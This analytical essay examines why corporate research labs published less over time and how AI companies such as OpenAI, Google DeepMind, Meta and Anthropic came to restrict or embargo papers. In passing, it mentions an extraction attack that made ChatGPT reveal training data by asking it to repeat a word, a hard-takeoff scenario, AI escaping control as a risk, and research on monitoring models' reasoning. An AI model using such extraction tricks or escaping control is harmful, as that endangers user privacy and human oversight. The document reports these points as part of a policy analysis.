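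Part of the fall came from new companies that had never published much. To remove this effect, Arora and colleagues followed the same companies over time and found a decline of about 20% per decade. Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut back by about 25% per decade, from an average of 19 articles a year to about 14. The decline was steepest in the most influential journals, while the number of articles in the least influential quarter of journals hardly changed.

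A company might do less research because research had become more expensive or because it had become less useful. Arora and colleagues used share prices to try to tell these explanations apart. If research had become more expensive, a company that had already done a lot of scientific work should have become more valuable, much as an existing house gains value when building costs rise. If research had become less useful to its owner, the existing work should have lost value.

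They measured a company's scientific work as a stock that loses 15% of its value each year:

stock this year = new articles + 0.85 × stock last year

Arora and colleagues gave more weight to articles that other scientists cited often, then estimated how much of a company's market value was associated with its stock of articles, after accounting for its patents, spending and other assets. Among companies that had published early on, one additional article was associated with about $900,000 of market value in the 1980s but only about $295,000 a decade later. The value associated with patents didn't fall. This favours the explanation that research had become less useful to the companies that paid for it, though a correlation with market value can't prove it.

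Arora and colleagues also considered whether companies were doing as much science as before but keeping more of it secret, and gave three reasons to doubt that secrecy was the main cause. A secretive company should withhold applied work first, but publication fell most in high-impact journals, which they assume print mostly basic research. Companies making acquisitions also began to pay less for firms with a record of published science, although a buyer that planned to keep future results secret should still have valued the scientists. Government surveys show that research's share of companies' research and development spending fell from 28% in 1985 to 21% in 2009.

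The argument about applied work is the weakest of the three. As Arora and colleagues admit in a note, a company can publish applied work safely if it has already patented it, so a secretive company might hold back basic science instead. The evidence from acquisitions is also limited, because only 836 of the companies bought in their 26,884 deals had published anything. The spending figures are the most direct evidence that companies shifted towards development. Yet business spending on research grew slowly after inflation, so secrecy could also have increased somewhat.

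### When rivals use the science

In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) asked why science had become less useful to the companies that owned it. They examined 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. Citations in a company's own patents show that its research is feeding its inventions, while citations in rivals' patents mean the research may have helped competitors. The study found that companies publish more when they use their own science and less when rivals use it.

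A working version, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), describes the method, which gives a citation more weight if the citing company sells in the same markets. But important science attracts both more papers and more citations, which could hide any negative effect of rivals' citations on publishing. The study therefore used differences in tax credits, which make research cheaper in some American states than in others. Rivals that receive larger credits file more patents, regardless of the quality of another company's science. With this correction, a doubling of rivals' citations was associated with about 10% fewer papers. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved cause and effect.

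Rivals' use of corporate science grew quickly. The American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021) reports that corporate patents were as likely to cite the company's own science as a rival's in 1990, but twice as likely to cite a rival's by 2015. In the working version, citation rates rose by about 350% for rivals' papers and 150% for the companies' own. Arora and colleagues estimate that these changes together could account for up to 40% of the fall in corporate publications.

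That figure is probably too high. They multiplied the large increase in citations directly by an estimate that describes the effect of small changes:

350% × 0.146 ≈ 51% fewer papers from rivals' use

150% × 0.083 ≈ 12% more papers from the company's own use

In their statistical model, the effect of each further increase shrinks as citations grow. Applying the same estimates in that way gives

4.5^(−0.146) × 2.5^(0.083) ≈ 0.87

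or about 13% fewer papers in total. Relative to sales, companies' publications fell by about 60% over the period, so rivals' use of their science would be a real but modest part of the explanation.

Arora and colleagues use PARC as an example because other companies profited from so much of its work, although the laser printer temporarily made up for this. Bell Labs also fits their account, since competitors could make more use of its telephone research after the breakup opened the equipment market.

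### Patents, start-ups and shareholders

Rivals' use of corporate science may have grown for several reasons. Competition may have become stronger, although Arora and colleagues point out that many American markets became more concentrated during these years. They suggest that leading companies may have kept their market power for less time, or that computers and networks may have spread knowledge faster. Odlyzko's comparison between xerography and superconductors supports the idea that rivals had become quicker to respond.

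Stronger patent protection could lead a company to publish less, for fear that rivals will patent the next step, or to publish more because its own patents protect it, as Ralph Bown had argued. The industry evidence mostly supports Bown. The life sciences have some of the strongest patent protection and had the smallest decline in publication. Drug companies in the 2018 study published more over time, although they too published less in the leading journals. Promoting patents can still reduce the number of papers, as it did at IBM, because patents and papers compete for the same scientists' time.

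Universities and start-ups gave large companies another source of inventions. A 1980 law encouraged American universities to patent and license the results of government-funded research, and venture capital helped university scientists start companies. Companies with more than 10,000 employees accounted for 73% of industry-funded research and development in 1985, but 51% in 2008. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that inventions from universities and public institutes reduced companies' demand for internal research, but that scientists trained at universities helped companies innovate.

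Odlyzko (1998), in *Outsourcing of research*, argued that companies were buying in more development but still doing almost as much of their own research as before. The shift toward outside sources may have come later, or it may have been easier to see in the products companies bought than in how they ran their laboratories. By 2007–2009, 49% of innovating companies in an American survey said the idea for their most important new product had come from outside.

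*The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) supports the view that large laboratories partly lost their purpose to universities and start-ups. It studied 1945 to 1980, when many companies ran laboratories mainly to understand and use discoveries made elsewhere. Companies needed such laboratories less once universities and start-ups began to turn discoveries into products. Only a small group of leading companies continued to invest in basic science, and the study describes them as more likely to have market power.

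The replacement may be incomplete. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that patents had become less likely to draw on the most novel science, and that this was associated with large companies' withdrawal from research, especially in physics and other physical sciences. Bell Labs' withdrawal from basic physics in 2008 was a late example.

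Pressure from shareholders is the hardest of these explanations to test. Investors did become more restless. About 12% of the shares on the New York Stock Exchange changed hands in 1960, compared with 73% in 1987. The 2018 study also shows that the market placed less value on published science. But that could mean investors had become too impatient to wait for results, or had correctly judged that companies would gain less from them. Acquisition prices fell too, and those were paid by managers who had studied the companies they were buying. But those managers answered to the same shareholders, so their lower offers don't show whether the impatience or the judgement came first.

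## How have AI companies' publication rules changed?

AI companies have changed their rules on publishing papers, whereas Bell Labs and IBM came to publish less mostly without tightening theirs. OpenAI, Google and Meta once encouraged their researchers to publish widely, but all three now seem to hold back work they would have released a few years earlier.

An AI company can release a paper explaining a method, the code to run it, or a model's weights, and it can release any of these without the others. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's help. Some models have public weights but no account of how the developer trained them, and some detailed papers describe models that outsiders can't run.

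### OpenAI

OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. It linked these promises to its non-profit status, which it said would let it build value for everyone rather than for shareholders.

Within weeks OpenAI's founders were discussing how long to keep its research open. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had asked Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, for counter-arguments to a blog post against open AI, according to a thread on Internal Tech Emails. In an email on 2 January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, discussed the post, which concerned a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open research could help an unscrupulous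 group with enough computing power to build the unsafe kind.

Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. OpenAI later published his remark that it was "totally OK to not share the science", along with Musk's reply, "Yup". In the full sentence, quoted by VentureBeat, Sutskever also called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Economists have found the same recruitment motive at older companies, but OpenAI hadn't mentioned it in its announcement.

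At first, the only reason OpenAI publicly gave for secrecy was safety. On an early "About" page, from when it had 60 staff, OpenAI promised not to "keep information private for private benefit", but expected to create formal processes for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce publication. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The charter doesn't repeat the promise about private benefit, but it doesn't give competition as a reason to publish less.

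OpenAI first withheld a major model in February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI published a paper on it but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University had released their own copy in August, so the last few months of delay probably did little to prevent misuse.

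According to The Decoder's summary of *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the fears about GPT-2 were overblown but led to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in steps and learning from each one. GPT-2's staged release restricted who could run the model but left the science mostly public. The paper on its successor, GPT-3, also gave many details, including the model's size (175 billion weights), its internal dimensions and the mix of texts it was trained on, though OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model.

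By then OpenAI had set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft had put in $1 billion. The larger change in what OpenAI published came with the GPT-4 technical report in March 2023. The report ran to about 100 pages and included exam scores and a long discussion of risks, but it left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

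The first of these was the kind of private benefit that OpenAI had once ruled out. Sutskever defended the decision in an interview with The Verge. FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports his view that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, because AI would eventually become too powerful for that to make sense. But he also told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason for now. FOX Business suggests another possible motive, that describing the training data could expose a company to copyright claims.

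Safety and competition both gave OpenAI a reason to withhold GPT-4's design, so outsiders can't easily tell how much safety contributed to the decision. The two motives are easier to separate when a result would embarrass the company but wouldn't help anyone build a dangerous model.

A 2025 dispute over OpenAI's economic research is closer to that case. According to a *Wired* report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four people said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. One was the economist Tom Cunningham's, in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between rigorous research and acting as OpenAI's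 "de facto advocacy arm".

OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, and that the team's work helps the public understand both the benefits of AI and its disruptions. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes an internal memo in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects. He added that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". A manager could reasonably want a paper on a problem to propose solutions too, but a research team that has to wait for a solution before reporting a problem may not report it for a long time.

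### Google from the transformer to ChatGPT

In June 2017 eight researchers working at Google posted "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer. Many earlier language systems read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so it can use many processors in parallel and train much faster. The paper gave the formulas, the size of each part, the training schedule and the training time for the larger model, which was three and a half days on eight graphics chips. The researchers also released code.

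"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in June 2017. Google had applied for a patent on the design a few weeks earlier, much as Bell Labs would have, but other companies went on to use it freely. OpenAI released its first transformer language model, GPT (the T stands for "transformer"), in 2018. All eight of the paper's authors had left Google by the end of 2023.

Google already reviewed papers before publication, partly to catch trade secrets. In 2020 it added a second check, according to a Reuters story by Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Internal web pages told researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on certain subjects, including face analysis, the classification of people by race or politics, and bias in Google's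 own services. The full list had dozens of entries, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. Three employees said the policy began in June. According to one of the pages, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

Reuters found that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper concerned recommendation systems such as YouTube's. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The draft had warned that such systems can promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published version says the systems can promote accurate information and diverse content, and doesn't mention Google's products.

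Another paper showed that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. A person familiar with the draft said that it had explained how such output could break copyright and European privacy law, and that the authors removed this discussion before Google approved the paper. The scientific finding stayed in, but the removed discussion might have been useful to someone suing Google.

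Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the company's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, among more than 1,000 projects. The three known requests are few compared with that output. There were probably others, since Reuters could learn only of cases that someone was willing to describe. Researchers who expected trouble may also have avoided the listed subjects.

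A dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models drew far more attention. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, had written it with colleagues and outside academics. She said that Google fired her in December 2020 after she questioned an order not to publish the paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, criticized the paper for dwelling on harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. He also wrote to staff that reviewers needed two weeks and had received the paper a day before its deadline.

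Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for how well they covered earlier work. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru's paper to a scholarly standard that it didn't apply to others. Reuters couldn't establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. Gebru and her co-authors published the paper the following March, so its argument still reached the public.

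Google's next known change was about competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is built on a transformer, in November 2022. In February 2023 Dean told his staff that Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into products, according to a *Washington Post* report discussed on Slashdot (2023). The report cited two anonymous people who knew about the meeting. FOX Business adds that Google began to move research into products faster, which would shorten the wait. Waiting for a product is still a much stricter rule than waiting for a patent application, which lawyers can draft in weeks. A product may take years, and many good results never lead to one.

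### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain group in April 2023. Before the merger, DeepMind had its own review committee, which it described in an article about its protein-structure program AlphaFold (DeepMind, 2022). The committee drew members from several disciplines and met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations for possible harm.

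In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that publishing research had become much harder at Google DeepMind. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), says researchers now needed several approvals. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes a six-month embargo on publishing work that DeepMind considered "strategic", which in practice meant papers on generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the delay was up to six months, so some papers may have come out sooner.

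The scientists also said that DeepMind had blocked some papers completely, including work that revealed sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of language models, or compared Gemini unfavourably with its rivals. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ITdaily, managers worried that such a paper would look hostile.

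DeepMind reportedly delayed papers on new training methods but refused to publish ones that showed Gemini performing badly. This may be because a six-month embargo lets Google use a new method while competitors work without it, whereas a paper about Gemini's poor performance would be just as embarrassing six months later unless Google's engineers had fixed the problem by then.

DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed and linked the change to the 2023 merger. ITdaily also reports that Gemini product teams had better access to the company's resources than research teams. DeepMind would therefore probably have produced fewer papers even without new rules, as IBM did when it directed its scientists towards patents.

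According to Xataka On, one researcher told the *Financial Times* that it was hard to picture DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today. Another called being unable to publish a "career killer", and some scientists said the restrictions were the direct reason they left.

Nicholas Carlini, who led the 2020 paper on models that repeat their training data, had said something similar under his own name four weeks before the newspaper's report. In a post titled *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he announced that he was leaving DeepMind after seven years. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably more difficult, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his immediate managers. He thought research on security flaws should be open by default, and papers should be free of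 both publicity and "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief".

Carlini's own publications show that DeepMind did not block every paper about a rival. In November 2023, he and his colleagues published a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever. They had told OpenAI about the problem 90 days earlier. If he is right about how he got papers out, this one may reflect his persistence more than DeepMind's policy. He worked on security and privacy, so his post is also weak evidence about papers on how to train a model.

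DeepMind's handling of AlphaFold is a public example that doesn't depend on anyone's recollection. In 2021 it published AlphaFold 2 with its code. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing projects of this importance so readily under the new rules. DeepMind had already become more cautious a year before the *Financial Times* report. In May 2024 DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without the code, and let scientists use it through a website with a daily limit. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest, and that November DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use. Outside pressure could still change a decision, at least for a tool that academics needed and that Google didn't sell to consumers.

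In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that many DeepMind employees had also signed a promise never to disparage the company, even after they left. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that two staff members described an internal discussion among dozens of colleagues. Google said that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and didn't plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google had begun to remove the clause from new contracts but not from existing ones. Although the clause doesn't determine which papers are published, it gives former employees a reason to stay anonymous when they describe a paper that Google refused to publish.

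Google also reorganised some of this work in 2026. In August it moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose access and independence. A month later Google launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for its researchers and outsiders. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, describes the institute as an attempt to make complex research accessible to the public. It gives Google another place to present research, but it doesn't show that papers have become easier to approve.

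### Meta

Meta founded its research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who made open publication one of its main attractions. Meta was more open about its Llama language models than OpenAI or Google were about theirs. It released the models' weights, and in 2024 it published a paper of about 90 pages on how it had trained the third generation.

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns. He had just created a separate group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired expensive researchers from competitors for it. heise online's *FAIR* reports that these hires frustrated some of Meta's older employees. Joelle Pineau, who had led FAIR, had announced her departure in April.

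That autumn *The Information* reported that FAIR's projects now needed a stricter internal review before release. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributes this to six people familiar with the matter and adds that some employees thought the review limited their scientific freedom. LeCun reportedly considered resigning in September, and in November he announced he was leaving to start his own company. Publication rules were only one of his disagreements with Meta. He had long argued that large language models were the wrong approach to advanced AI, and the company had just appointed someone else as chief scientist of the new group.

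### Anthropic and DeepSeek

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, has never been fully open about its research. In its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it generally doesn't publish work that makes AI systems more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It does publish research on how to make AI safe.

Carlini, who left DeepMind and later joined Anthropic, gives a slightly different reason for the same division. After more than twenty hours of conversations with Anthropic's staff, he understood that the company treats training the best models as product development, which it keeps private, and safety as research, which it publishes because safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". He hadn't yet worked there when he gave this account, and he acknowledged that he had received special assurances and didn't know whether others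 would get them.

The line between the research Anthropic publishes and the research it withholds isn't always clear. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, and Anthropic has to decide whether to publish it. The policy also suits Anthropic's business, since the work it withholds is what competitors would most like to read.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published much more about how it trains its models. In December 2024 it released the weights of its V3 model, along with a report that gave the model's size (671 billion weights), the amount of training text and the computing time. In the report, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million.

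DeepSeek's next release, R1, disclosed something that OpenAI had kept private. In September 2024 OpenAI had introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI described the training only in general terms and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which worked in a similar way, and a paper on how it had trained the model. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and a program gives each answer a reward, r. The training then scores answer i by comparing it with the others:

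Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Within days, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, used a similar method to teach a small model a number puzzle for less than $30.

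DeepSeek didn't release R1's training data, but it submitted its paper on the model to peer review, a step American companies usually skip for their main models. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025 after eight referees had examined it, and DeepSeek added details about data and safety in response to their comments.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained its policy of open publication in a 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said that secrecy could protect a company only briefly, that its real advantage was what its team had learned, and that publishing helped attract talent. DeepSeek was then still trying to catch up and make its name. Other Chinese developers have been less consistent. Alibaba released the weights of many of its Qwen models, but in September 2025 it offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service.

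### Who has to approve a paper?

The table sets out what is known about each company's review. "Unknown" in the second column means that neither the company nor the people who spoke to reporters identified the reviewers.

| Company and period | Who reviews the work | Grounds for delay or refusal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, from 2020 | Ordinary reviewers, plus legal, policy and public relations staff on sensitive topics | Trade secrets; legal, political or reputational risk | Internal web pages and employees, one of them named |
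| DeepMind, 2022 | A committee that met every two weeks | Possible harm | The company's own article |
| Google, from 2023 | Unknown | The result isn't yet in a product | Two anonymous people |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Several people, whose positions are unknown | Value to rivals; damage to Gemini's image; seeming hostile | Seven anonymous scientists; Carlini confirms that approval became harder |
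| Meta's FAIR, 2025 | Internal reviewers | Unknown | Six anonymous people |
| OpenAI's economists, 2025 | Unknown | Findings about economic harm | Four anonymous people and an internal memo |
| Anthropic, from 2023 | Unknown | The work would make AI more capable | The company's own statement; Carlini |

Google's 2020 procedure is the best documented because Reuters obtained the written rules and had drafts to compare with published papers. Almost all the detail about the later tightening at Google, Meta and OpenAI comes from anonymous sources. The many articles about DeepMind's embargo all repeat the same *Financial Times* report, so they add little to one another.

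The seven anonymous scientists are a tiny part of DeepMind's staff, and researchers whose papers were refused are more likely to call a reporter than those whose papers were approved quickly. Their accounts are much better evidence that an embargo exists than of how many papers it affects. The companies have largely confirmed the main point, however. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would be more careful, and OpenAI gave its reasons in the GPT-4 report. The weakest claims are about motive, such as whether a manager blocked a paper because it was unsound or because it made Gemini look bad.

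### What the companies still publish

Safety research has remained the most open area, as OpenAI predicted in its charter. In July 2025, more than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published a paper on monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. OpenAI also runs a blog for early or narrow results in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In the first post, *Hello World*, OpenAI compared the blog to a lab notebook and said it was for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published".

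Anthropic publishes long papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In 2024, it described how it found millions of recognisable concepts in one of its Claude models. Outsiders could read the method but couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude, because Anthropic keeps the weights private. That year, Google DeepMind released tools for similar research on Gemma 2, a smaller model whose weights are public, so anyone with a suitable computer could check DeepMind's results.

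Companies also publish a system card or model card with most major models. The card describes how the developer tested the model and what risks it found, but usually reveals little about how the developer built it. OpenAI, Google and others have promised governments that they will report such information, but they decide when. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described delays at OpenAI and Google. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, and Fortune (2025) reports that a simplified six-page card followed three weeks later. A group of British lawmakers called this a breach of trust. Google had described the release as a preview, but the public could already use the model.

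AI companies publish their mathematical results in the most detail. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an open problem since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two similar formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a large table in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the table's width. The proofs show that no method using additions and multiplications can find the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the width.

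The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted on his blog that both companies also released versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. A mathematician can therefore verify the result without trusting either company or having access to its model. The company gives up little by publishing a proof, because the text doesn't reveal the size of the model, its training data or how its developers taught it mathematics. The companies apply a different rule when others could use the mathematics to do harm, and less than two weeks later they withheld their methods for attacking cryptography.

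## Where does the comparison with AI companies hold, and where does it fail?

Scientists at AI companies want credit for their results, as scientists at Bell Labs did, and their employers have the same choice between publishing them, patenting them and keeping them secret. But the older parent companies lost little by publishing, and most of the conditions that made this so are weaker today.

| Condition | Bell Labs, IBM and PARC | AI companies |
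|---|---|---|
| Source of money | A telephone monopoly; dominant positions in computers and copiers | Advertising at Google; investors and contested customers at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| From research to product | Often a decade or more | Often months |
| Patents | Strong for devices, weak for software | Possible for training methods, but hard to enforce |
| Speed of copying | Years for a device, less for software | Days to months for a published training method |
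| Movement of staff | Few left PARC before 1980 | Companies recruit heavily from one another |
| Fear of antitrust | Lawsuits and decrees aimed at patents | Cases about other conduct |
| Danger from misuse | Mainly codes and military work | Cyberattacks, weapons and AI that escapes control |

### Money, time and staff

AT&T's monopoly gave Bell Labs time as well as money. *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (Gertner, 2026) gives the example of the cellular telephone network, which the laboratory's engineers conceived in the late 1940s and first tested in Chicago in the late 1970s. A competitor who read about the idea in 1950 could have done little with it for decades. Gertner also reports that John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, thought managers probably understood that competitors might improve on the laboratory's inventions and use them against AT&T. The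 managers accepted this risk, which was far in the future.

AI companies have much less time to earn back what they spend. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and a company has to recover that before a competitor releases something better. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that a company with a narrow lead may do best to keep its strongest model for its own products and sell customers access only to older ones. IBM and Xerox also withheld research that was this close to a product.

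Google is the closest match to AT&T, because its search business paid for its AI research. It published the transformer in 2017, when no other company seriously threatened that business, and tightened its publication rules soon after ChatGPT became a serious threat. This fits the idea that a company with a protected market can publish openly with less risk. DeepSeek doesn't fit, since it publishes freely without a monopoly, though it also had less of a lead to lose.

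Secrets also leak faster when researchers change jobs. Quartz reports that Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants AI systems to run physical experiments, hired more than 20 researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Google. California, where many of these companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. A company that expects to lose a secret within a year gives up less by publishing it. Secrecy still has some value, though, because a paper gives the secret to every competitor at once, not just to a departing researcher's new employer.

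### A constructed example: halving the cost of training

Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a method that halves the cost of training a large model, from $2 billion to $1 billion, without making the model worse. Each of the company's three competitors would save as much if they knew the method. To compare the rules fairly, assume that today's patent law applies throughout.

At Bell Labs in 1954, the researcher records the method in a notebook and writes a paper. The department head approves it. The Patent Department applies for patents on the method and any variations the paper suggests, then releases the paper, probably within months. AT&T offers a licence to anyone on reasonable terms. By Ralph Bown's reasoning, the company has shared the knowledge without loss.

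At IBM in 1975, a committee decides whether to patent the method, disclose it in the *Technical Disclosure Bulletin* or do nothing. With the government's antitrust suit in progress, IBM is disclosing far more inventions than it patents, so the committee might well choose disclosure and let competitors use the method for free. If managers regard the research as exploratory, as they did Ted Codd's, the researcher can also publish a full paper. But a method that saves $1 billion on the next product is hardly exploratory, so IBM is more likely to say nothing, as with the 801 processor, which it began designing that year.

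As of 2025, several people have to approve a DeepMind paper before it is published. They hold papers they consider strategic for up to six months, and may refuse to release them at all. If a training run takes three months, a six-month delay lets Google finish two models and save $2 billion before its competitors read about the method. The delay protects Google even without a patent, but only until someone else finds the method or a researcher takes it to another company.

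The comparison with Bell Labs fails on patent enforcement, because infringement is harder to detect in AI. When a competitor sold a transistor, AT&T could buy one and take it apart. Nobody can tell from a finished model whether its developer used a patented method to make training cheaper, because the training took place inside a data centre and the model behaves the same either way. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg raises this problem and suggests that enforcement may matter as much as whether training methods qualify for patents.

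A little arithmetic shows how much protection is lost. Let R be the price of a licence and p the chance that the patent's owner can detect and prove copying. American courts can triple the damages for deliberate infringement, so a competitor that copies in secret expects to pay at most

p × 3R

Copying is therefore cheaper than buying a licence whenever p is below one third. If R is $100 million and p is 5%, the owner can expect about $15 million from each competitor, or $45 million from all three, compared with $300 million if they all bought licences. Meanwhile, each competitor saves $1 billion on every run.

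This leaves out legal costs and the chance that a court orders the competitor to stop using the method, which would make copying riskier. Detection is also possible, since an employee who changes jobs may reveal what a former employer does. But an American patent on a method generally covers only work done in the United States, so a competitor could train its model elsewhere.

The patent would still secure the company's own freedom to use the method, which Bown said was all the Bell System wanted. An AI company that wanted only this could follow the 1954 rules today. The rules fail for a company that needs to stay ahead of its competitors. They also fail as a way of trading inventions, because a competitor that can copy a method without being detected has little reason to offer its own patents in return.

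### What AI companies patent

If patents on training methods protect little, companies whose main asset is knowing how to train models should file few of them. Figures from IFI Claims, a company that tracks patents, mostly fit this prediction. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) cites them to report that Google filed 671 US applications for AI patents in 2025 and Microsoft filed 585, while OpenAI filed 27, Anthropic seven, and DeepSeek and xAI none. *IFI CLAIMS*, by Digital Science, which owns IFI Claims, adds that Alibaba filed four.

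What AI companies' patents cover is better evidence than how many they have. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counted 35 OpenAI filings worldwide in late 2025. They covered product features such as image generation and text editing, not the basic design of its models. Competitors can see a product feature, so a patent on one is easier to enforce. PatentVest, a patent consultancy, found the same at Anthropic, which owned about 17 groups of related patents but had filed only about one itself, on an AI agent that operates a computer. Anthropic had bought nearly all the others, and the oldest came from IBM.

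Other explanations are possible. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies, and patent portfolios take years to build. PatentVest points out that applications stay hidden for about 18 months, so recent filings on training methods may not have appeared yet. Google clearly thinks some training patents are worth having, since it spent years pursuing one in what became the leading American case on the subject.

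The case, *Ex parte Desjardins*, concerns DeepMind's method for training a model on one task after another without losing what it learned earlier, according to Foley & Lardner's *From Abstract to Applied*. Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) reports that the patent office's appeal board rejected the application as obvious in March 2025. The board also decided, on its own initiative, that the method was an abstract mathematical idea, which American law doesn't allow anyone to patent. In July it refused to reconsider, citing *Recentive v. Fox*, a new appeals court ruling that a company can't get a patent just by applying established machine-learning methods to new data.

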